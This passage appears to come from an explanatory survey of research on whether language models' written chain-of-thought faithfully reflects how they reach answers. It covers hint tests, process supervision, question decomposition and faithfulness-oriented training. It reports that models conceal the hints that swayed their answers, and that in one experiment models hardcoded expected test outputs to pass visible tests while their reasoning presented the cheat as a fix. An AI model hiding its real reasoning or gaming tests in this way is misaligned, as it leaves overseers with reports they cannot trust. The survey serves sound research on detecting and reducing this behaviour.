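This result depends on a relaxed definition of faithfulness. Suppose the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 × 2", and the model writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. METR would count that as faithful because the model wrote out the whole calculation, even though it invented the dream. A stricter standard requires the model to acknowledge the clue, and models did not do so reliably even when the clues were complex.

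METR also used an unnatural prompt to get models to use the clues consistently, which may have made them mention the clues more often. METR tried other prompts meant to make the models less open and got similar results. The experiment is good evidence that a model has to write down a calculation it can't do otherwise, but much weaker evidence that the model will say where the calculation came from.

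Models can also do more without written steps as they improve. Boppana and colleagues could read the final answer earlier in the full DeepSeek-R1 than in smaller models trained on its traces. A new model may solve a problem before writing anything, even if its predecessor had to write out the steps, so researchers would need to repeat these tests for each new model.

### Is leaving out the hint the same as giving a false reason?

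Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests don't distinguish false explanations from incomplete ones. A model's computation involves far more than a few sentences can describe, so every trace leaves something out. They accept that some traces are unfaithful, but they don't think leaving out the hint is enough to prove that a trace is.

In their main experiments with three small models, the steps left out the hint in at least 80% of the cases where it had changed the answer. When the researchers replaced these steps with three dots, the answer often changed, in up to 60% of cases for one model with one type of hint. Many of the steps had therefore been influencing the answer even though they didn't mention the hint.

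Their best argument comes from separating two routes by which the hint can act. Let x be the question, xₕ the question with the hint, c the steps written without the hint, and cₕ the steps written with it. Let p be the probability of the hinted answer. On average over many questions,

direct effect = p(xₕ, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, cₕ) − p(x, c)

To measure the indirect effect, the researchers take steps written under the professor's influence, check that they don't mention him, and place them after a question that doesn't mention him either. Suppose this raises the probability of choosing 32 for the triangle from 2% to 40%. The hint's indirect effect, through steps that never mention it, is then 38 percentage points. This effect was reliably different from zero for all three models on all three sets of questions.

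This shows that the steps helped determine the answer. *Unfaithful Chain of Thought as Nudged Reasoning* describes a similar process, in which hidden information repeatedly tips a model towards one plausible statement rather than another. In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues also found that, on commonsense and analytical problems, models distilled from reasoning models relied heavily on their steps, while other models often wrote them after settling on an answer.

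Zaman and Srivastava also generated many traces for each question and found that the chance of at least one mentioning the hint rose with the number of attempts. For one model given the professor's hint, that chance reached nearly 90% with 16 attempts. They take this as a sign that the single traces were merely incomplete. But a model that mentions the professor in only 13% of its traces would do so at least once in 16 attempts about 89% of the time. Most users read only one trace. The AI judge that looked for mentions found only 31% of those that people found, though the results of the other tests held up when the researchers excluded every trace containing words from the hint.

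They are right that a missing hint doesn't make the written steps false, but whether the omission matters depends on what the reader wants to know. If the model writes 5 + 12 + 13 = 32 because of the professor and doesn't mention the professor, the trace correctly shows which sum produced the answer, but not why the model got an easy sum wrong. The biased admissions officer similarly left out how he had chosen his criterion.

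### Is it confabulation?

Models' explanations most resemble human confabulation when the real cause is something nobody would offer as a reason. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers favoured the stockings on the right, but they talked about the knit and not the position. When the models in Turpin's study favoured a particular letter, their explanations likewise discussed the content of the options and gave no sign of the letter's influence.

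*Post Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* describes something closer to the card trick with photographs. The researchers altered the internal activity of a Gemma model to push it towards a wrong answer, and it sometimes invented false facts to support that answer. Unlike the people in the card trick, who spoke only after choosing, Gemma wrote its false facts before its answer, so they may have helped to produce it.

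Confabulation also has to be sincere, and it isn't clear what sincerity would mean for a language model. Some of the evidence doesn't fit the comparison either. In more than half of Young's cases, words connected with the hint appeared in the trace but not in the final answer. A shopper who had thought about the position of the stockings but mentioned only the knit would not be confabulating, because she would be leaving out a reason she was aware of.

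Models are much easier to test than people, because a researcher can rerun the same question many times. Suppose a model chooses 32 for the triangle in 60 of 100 runs with the professor's hint and in 5 of 100 without it. The hint would be responsible for about 55 of the 60. The researcher can then delete a step, change a number or move the steps to another prompt, and run the model again. Researchers can also examine the model's internal activity, which is how Anthropic found that Claude hadn't added by carrying the 1, as it said it had.

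Editing has its own weakness because the model did not write the edited step. Jia and Mu accept that no model would naturally produce some of the statements they inserted. A person who finds a strange number in her own notes may trust it or may suspect that someone else wrote it, and neither reaction shows how she uses notes that nobody has changed.

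## Does supervising each step make the steps more faithful?

Researchers can use hints and edited steps to catch unfaithful reasoning after a model has learned it, but developers would rather train models whose steps they can trust from the start. Process supervision seems like an obvious way to do this. If people check every step as well as the answer, a model should have less room to reach the answer in a way they wouldn't approve of.

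Ought, the nonprofit behind the programming relay, argued for process supervision in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022). Many important questions have no outcome to train on. A policy's effects over 30 years, for example, take 30 years to observe. But people often trust work before they see the result. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it. Similarly, someone deciding whether to take iron supplements could have a model search for studies, discard the badly designed ones and summarise the rest. She can check each task without knowing how the supplements will affect her.

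Ought also worried that models would game outcome measurements. These measurements are usually stand-ins for what people want, and a capable system may find it easier to corrupt them than to do the work. If people instead reward each step for seeming sensible before any outcome is measured, the system gains nothing by corrupting a later measurement.

Both arguments assume that the steps people grade are the ones that produce the answer. In the systems Ought had in mind, this would be largely true by design, because separate components would each do one job and pass on the result. A component that summarises studies, for example, can't use a study it never received. But a language model writing a chain of thought can draw on the whole question at every point, so its answer may not depend on the steps at all.

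Ought expected developers to face strong pressure to train whole systems on their final results, and expected this training to gradually make the components impossible to understand separately. It hoped that a process-based system could protect itself by rejecting changes that blurred the components' roles. One reader replied that the people running the system would have little reason to include such a rule, and that separate components were more likely to survive because developers could save money by reusing them. The success of R1-Zero, which learned from final answers, suggests that the pressure was real.

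### How step grading works

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, describe how OpenAI collected step grades for competition mathematics. In one of their problems, the denominator of a fraction is 7 less than 3 times the numerator, and the fraction equals 2/5. The task is to find the numerator, which is 14. A model might write this solution, which contains one wrong step:

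| Step | Grade |
|---|---|
| Call the numerator x, so the denominator is 3x − 7 | Right |
| x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 | Right |
| 5x = 2(3x − 7) | Right |
| 5x = 6x − 7 | Wrong |
| x = 7 | None |

The fourth step should be 5x = 6x − 14. The last step follows correctly from the mistake, but OpenAI's raters stopped at the first wrong step. Outcome supervision would show that 7 is the wrong answer but not where the solution went wrong.

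Raters could also mark a step as neutral if it was valid but unhelpful or subtly misleading. They knew the right answer but had no model solution that might have biased them towards one method. The training set contained about 800,000 grades for 75,000 solutions. Most of the solutions were wrong because the researchers picked ones that their best grader so far had mistakenly rated highly.

A second model, called a process reward model, then learns to predict the grades. Lightman and colleagues scored a solution with n steps as

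score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where pᵢ is the grader's probability that step i is right. If the grader gives "5x = 6x − 7" a probability of 0.05, the whole solution scores at most 0.05, however good the other steps look. Developers can use the scores to choose the best of many attempts or as rewards in reinforcement learning.

Human grades are expensive, so some researchers generate them automatically. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) describes a method that has a model continue from each step eight times and grades the step by whether the continuations reach the right answer. This measures how likely a step is to lead to the right answer, which isn't quite the same as whether the step is right. A step that reads "the numerator is probably 14", with no working, would get a high grade if its continuations reached the right answer.

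Some newer graders, including one in *ScalePRM* (2025), generate a reason before judging each step. Those reasons may or may not be faithful to the grader's own computation.

### What the early comparisons measured

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared the two kinds of supervision on school mathematics, using a 70-billion-parameter model. For process supervision, the model imitated human-written solutions. For outcome supervision, it learned from its own attempts that reached the right answer. In some versions, a grader then helped choose among 96 attempts at each problem.

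For each version in the table, raters checked the steps of 200 solutions with right final answers.

| Training | Grader | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own attempts with right answers | None | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | None | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Own attempts with right answers | Trained on final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
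| Human solutions | Trained on step grades | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Process supervision made little difference to the final answers but substantially reduced the share of right answers with faulty steps. It also needed much more human writing, since a final answer is only a few tokens long and a full solution may have hundreds. The error rates for steps are imprecise because raters often disagreed. The 19.8% error rate would be 7.9% counting only errors that both raters found, and 31.7% counting errors that either found. But the model that imitated human solutions did better by either count.

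The grader trained only on final answers judged steps fairly well. It agreed with human step grades 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it had trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step was easier for it than working out the answer. They warn that this may not apply outside mathematics, where bad steps may lead to highly rated results more often. For example, a model could raise users' reported satisfaction by manipulating them.

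Lightman and colleagues found a clearer benefit for final answers, using harder problems and graders based on GPT-4. Their step grader, trained on ratings of individual steps, chose a right answer for 78.2% of 500 competition problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it chose correctly 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a grader trained on final answers and 61.3% for taking the most common answer. Because the two graders had learned from different solutions, the researchers also trained smaller graders on identical ones, using the large step grader in place of human raters, and step grading again did better.

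The researchers concluded that process supervision has a "negative alignment tax", meaning that developers who use it for safety also get a more capable system. Their experiment supports only the claim about capability. They judged the chosen solutions by their final answers and didn't use the step grades to train the model that wrote the solutions, so the study can't show whether a model trained on step grades would write better steps.

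### A correct step may not be a faithful one

An error printed by Uesato and colleagues shows the difference between a correct step and a faithful one. The model had to work out how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. It correctly calculated that he uses 6 masks a day, then wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day", multiplied 6 by 2 and gave the right answer, 12. The quoted sentence is nonsense, so the solution counted as having a wrong step. But the model may well have reached 12 by multiplying 6 by 2, as it wrote, in which case that calculation was faithful.

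The opposite can happen in the triangle problem, where a grader should mark every step correct even if the model had arrived at the answer 30 before writing them.

A step grader bases its score on the question x and the written steps c, so the reward has the form

R(x, c)

The reward doesn't depend directly on the model's internal computation, just as the loss for supervised fine-tuning doesn't depend directly on the solver's thinking. Two models that write the same steps earn the same reward, even if only one uses the steps to reach its answer. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that written reasoning need not represent a model's internal reasoning, most of which may happen in the network's activations. They measured whether steps were correct, but neither they nor Lightman and colleagues measured whether the steps were faithful.

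Grading steps could still improve faithfulness indirectly. If a model can't solve a problem without writing out its work, learning to write correct steps gives it correct intermediate results to use. On an easier problem, it may keep solving the problem as before and only learn to add a derivation that the grader approves. Rewarding how steps look can change a model's wording without changing its behaviour. *VeriGate* (2026) similarly argues that a model trained directly on step scores can exploit the grader's quirks without reasoning any better.

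### Why DeepSeek avoided step graders

DeepSeek tried process reward models while developing R1 and gave them up. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that it is hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to tell whether an intermediate step is right. Automatic grades may be poor, and people can't grade enough steps by hand. DeepSeek also expected a model to learn to exploit any grader that was itself a trained model. Retraining the grader would take more computing power and complicate the training process.

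DeepSeek did find step graders good at choosing among several finished attempts, which is how Lightman's team used theirs. The model writing the solutions probably has much less chance to exploit the grader's mistakes in that role, because it isn't learning from the scores. Uesato and colleagues had trained a model against step grades without obvious trouble, but on a much smaller scale. Their model made about as many errors as one trained against the grader that had learned from final answers.

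These objections are about cost and reliability, so they would apply even if every step were faithful. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proposes checking steps with fixed rules instead of a learned grader, for example by testing whether a step's output has the declared type. Fixed rules leave less for a model to exploit, but they work only where a program can distinguish good steps from bad ones.

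### Answering each part separately

Another approach is to change how the model produces its steps. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, applied factored cognition to a model similar to Anthropic's Claude 1.3. They gave it 1,200 multiple-choice questions, such as whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore.

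The model first wrote smaller questions, such as when each band formed. It answered each one in a separate context that left out the original question and the other parts. If a question depended on an earlier answer, the model copied that answer into it. Finally, the model received the original question with the smaller questions and their answers (1996 for The Shins and 2004 for Paramore) and chose an option.

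The researchers compared this with ordinary chain of thought. They also had the model write the same kind of smaller questions and answers in one continuous text, to separate the effect of the format from the effect of isolation.

| Measure | Chain of thought | Smaller questions, one text | Smaller questions, separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after a planted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
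| Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

The format alone made answers depend more on the steps, but it also made the model more likely to adopt the user's wrong suggestion. Separate contexts greatly reduced the suggestion's influence. The researchers never saw the model mention the suggestion in its steps, so a reader couldn't have seen the influence that lowered its accuracy.

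Answering the smaller questions in separate contexts was considerably less accurate than an ordinary chain of thought. The model got 79.7% right with worked examples but no written reasoning, 86.0% with a chain of thought, and 81.8% with separate contexts. Some of the smaller questions made no sense without the original question, and the model sometimes asked them again without fixing them. Participants in Ought's relay had similar trouble when they received part of a problem without enough context.

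Isolation works because only written text can pass from one context to another. Let x be the original question, including the user's suggestion, and let qᵢ and aᵢ be the smaller questions and their answers. In one continuous text, the probability of an answer is

p(aᵢ | x, q₁, a₁, …, qᵢ)

so the suggestion in x can affect every answer without appearing in any of the steps. In a separate context, the probability is

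p(aᵢ | qᵢ)

The suggestion can sway the date the model gives for Paramore only by affecting the wording of the smaller question. That question must also include any earlier result the model needs. This is close to the kind of system Ought's argument requires.

The suggestion can still influence the final answer in two ways. The model writes the smaller questions after reading the suggestion, so it could choose ones that favour the suggested answer. It also sees the suggestion again when it makes its final choice, and could ignore the answers it has collected. Isolation limits what information each smaller answer could have used, but it doesn't explain how the model produced any single answer, such as 2004.

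The results with planted mistakes are harder to interpret, since some of the increase from 9.6% to 33.6% could have come from the model being worse at catching errors. The experiment also used only one model and did not train it. Radhakrishnan and colleagues thought training might reduce the loss of accuracy.

### Training the answer to depend on the steps

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, tried to build a similar restriction into training. With P for the prompt, C for the chain of thought and A for the answer, they want

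H(A | C) to be low and I(P; A | C) to be near zero

H(A | C) measures how uncertain a reader would still be about the answer after reading the steps. I(P; A | C) measures how much more that reader would learn about the answer from the prompt. The answer should also change when someone changes the steps.

The researchers kept the attempts and rewards of ordinary reinforcement learning but changed how each attempt updated the model. While calculating the update, one of their four methods blocks the answer from drawing directly on the prompt, so information from the prompt has to reach the answer through the steps. Another, CoT Gradient, lets only the text of the chain of thought contribute directly to the update. Neither method needs a grader to judge the steps.

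In one experiment, a small model was given arithmetic problems along with a guess from a "Stanford professor" that was right 75% of the time. Ordinary training made the model follow the professor more and more, even when the guess was wrong, while its steps seldom included the guess. All four new methods made the guess appear in the steps much more often. To check whether only the wording had changed, the researchers altered the guess either in the prompt or in the steps. Under ordinary training, the answer depended increasingly on the copy in the prompt, but with most of the new methods it depended at least as much on the copy in the steps.

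Another experiment rewarded models when their repairs to faulty programs passed a set of visible tests. The models learned to cheat by listing the expected result for each visible test in their programs, which then passed only about a third of the hidden tests. After ordinary training, the steps almost never revealed the list. Three of the new methods made the steps reveal it much more often, but the models continued to cheat.

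The wording could be misleading even when the list appeared. In one printed example, the model writes in its steps that the program can't handle an empty list, then introduces the cheating code as "a corrected version". A programmer would spot the trick in the code, but the surrounding sentences don't reveal it.

CoT Gradient also helped with hints that weren't in the training data. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics without hints, then tested it with wrong hints. It followed them about as often as a model with ordinary training, and the two models did equally well without hints. But when the CoT Gradient model followed a hint, its steps revealed the hint around 90% of the time, while the other model's steps revealed hints less and less often as training went on.

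These results are encouraging, but steps can meet the formal conditions without being faithful. Suppose a model writes 5 + 12 + 13 = 32 because of the professor and then answers 32. A reader could predict the answer perfectly from the steps, seeing the prompt would not improve the prediction, and changing the 32 in the steps would probably change the answer. The steps would meet all three conditions without mentioning the professor. Blocking the route from prompt to answer doesn't stop a hint from affecting the steps without being mentioned in them. The evidence that hints and cheating became visible is therefore more convincing than the scores on these conditions. Jia and colleagues also acknowledge that their measures are only indirect signs of what a model computes, and they trained no model larger than 12 billion parameters.

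In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), Hase and Potts reward a model when its steps help another model predict how it would answer a changed version of the question. If the model wrote that it followed the professor's guess, that would help the other model predict that the answer will change when the guess is removed, while a polished but false calculation would not. This is a better target than whether the steps look right, but a developer has to choose changes that expose the real influence. If every version of the question includes the professor's guess, the model can leave it out of its steps without making the predictions any worse.

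### When more supervised steps hurt

Training on more steps can also make a model reason worse before it reasons better. *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?* (Takanami and Pehlevan, 2026) shows this mathematically for a model much simpler than a language model. In each task, the model estimates D unknown numbers from L examples. The teacher's trace starts with a guess of zero for each number and improves the guesses over K steps. The model learns to predict each step from the examples and the current guesses, then has to continue for more steps than it saw in training.

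With M training tasks, the model learns the teacher's rule exactly if

M(K − 1)/D > max(1, D/L)

The formula uses K − 1 because the first step always starts from zero, so the model can't learn from it how to use its current guesses. With 100 unknown numbers and 75 examples per task, the model needs about 134 tasks with two-step traces, or 34 with five-step traces. (The result is exact only for very large problems.) Longer traces can therefore make up for fewer tasks, provided the extra steps aren't repetitive.

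When there are fewer examples than unknown numbers, adding supervised steps can at first make long reasoning much worse. With very few supervised steps, the model adds nearly the same correction each time without properly taking account of its current guess. An error z then grows steadily:

zₜ₊₁ = zₜ + b

With more supervised steps, the model starts to use its current guess but does so incorrectly, which multiplies earlier errors:

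zₜ₊₁ = r zₜ + b

If b is 1 and r is 1.1, the error after 50 steps is 50 in the first case and about 1,164 in the second. With still more supervised steps, the errors no longer grow without limit, and eventually the model learns the right rule. Takanami and Pehlevan found a similar pattern in experiments with somewhat more realistic networks.

The written steps in this model are faithful by design, because each new guess depends only on the examples and the previous guess. They can still go badly wrong, so making a model depend on its steps doesn't make them reliable.

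A developer who sees performance fall after adding some traces might wrongly conclude that the traces are bad, when the model needs more of them. Takanami and Pehlevan point to a 2026 study by Ren and colleagues in which language models got worse and then recovered while training on long traces. That dip appeared as training went on, whereas the dip in the theory depends on how many steps the training data contain, so the two dips may have different causes.
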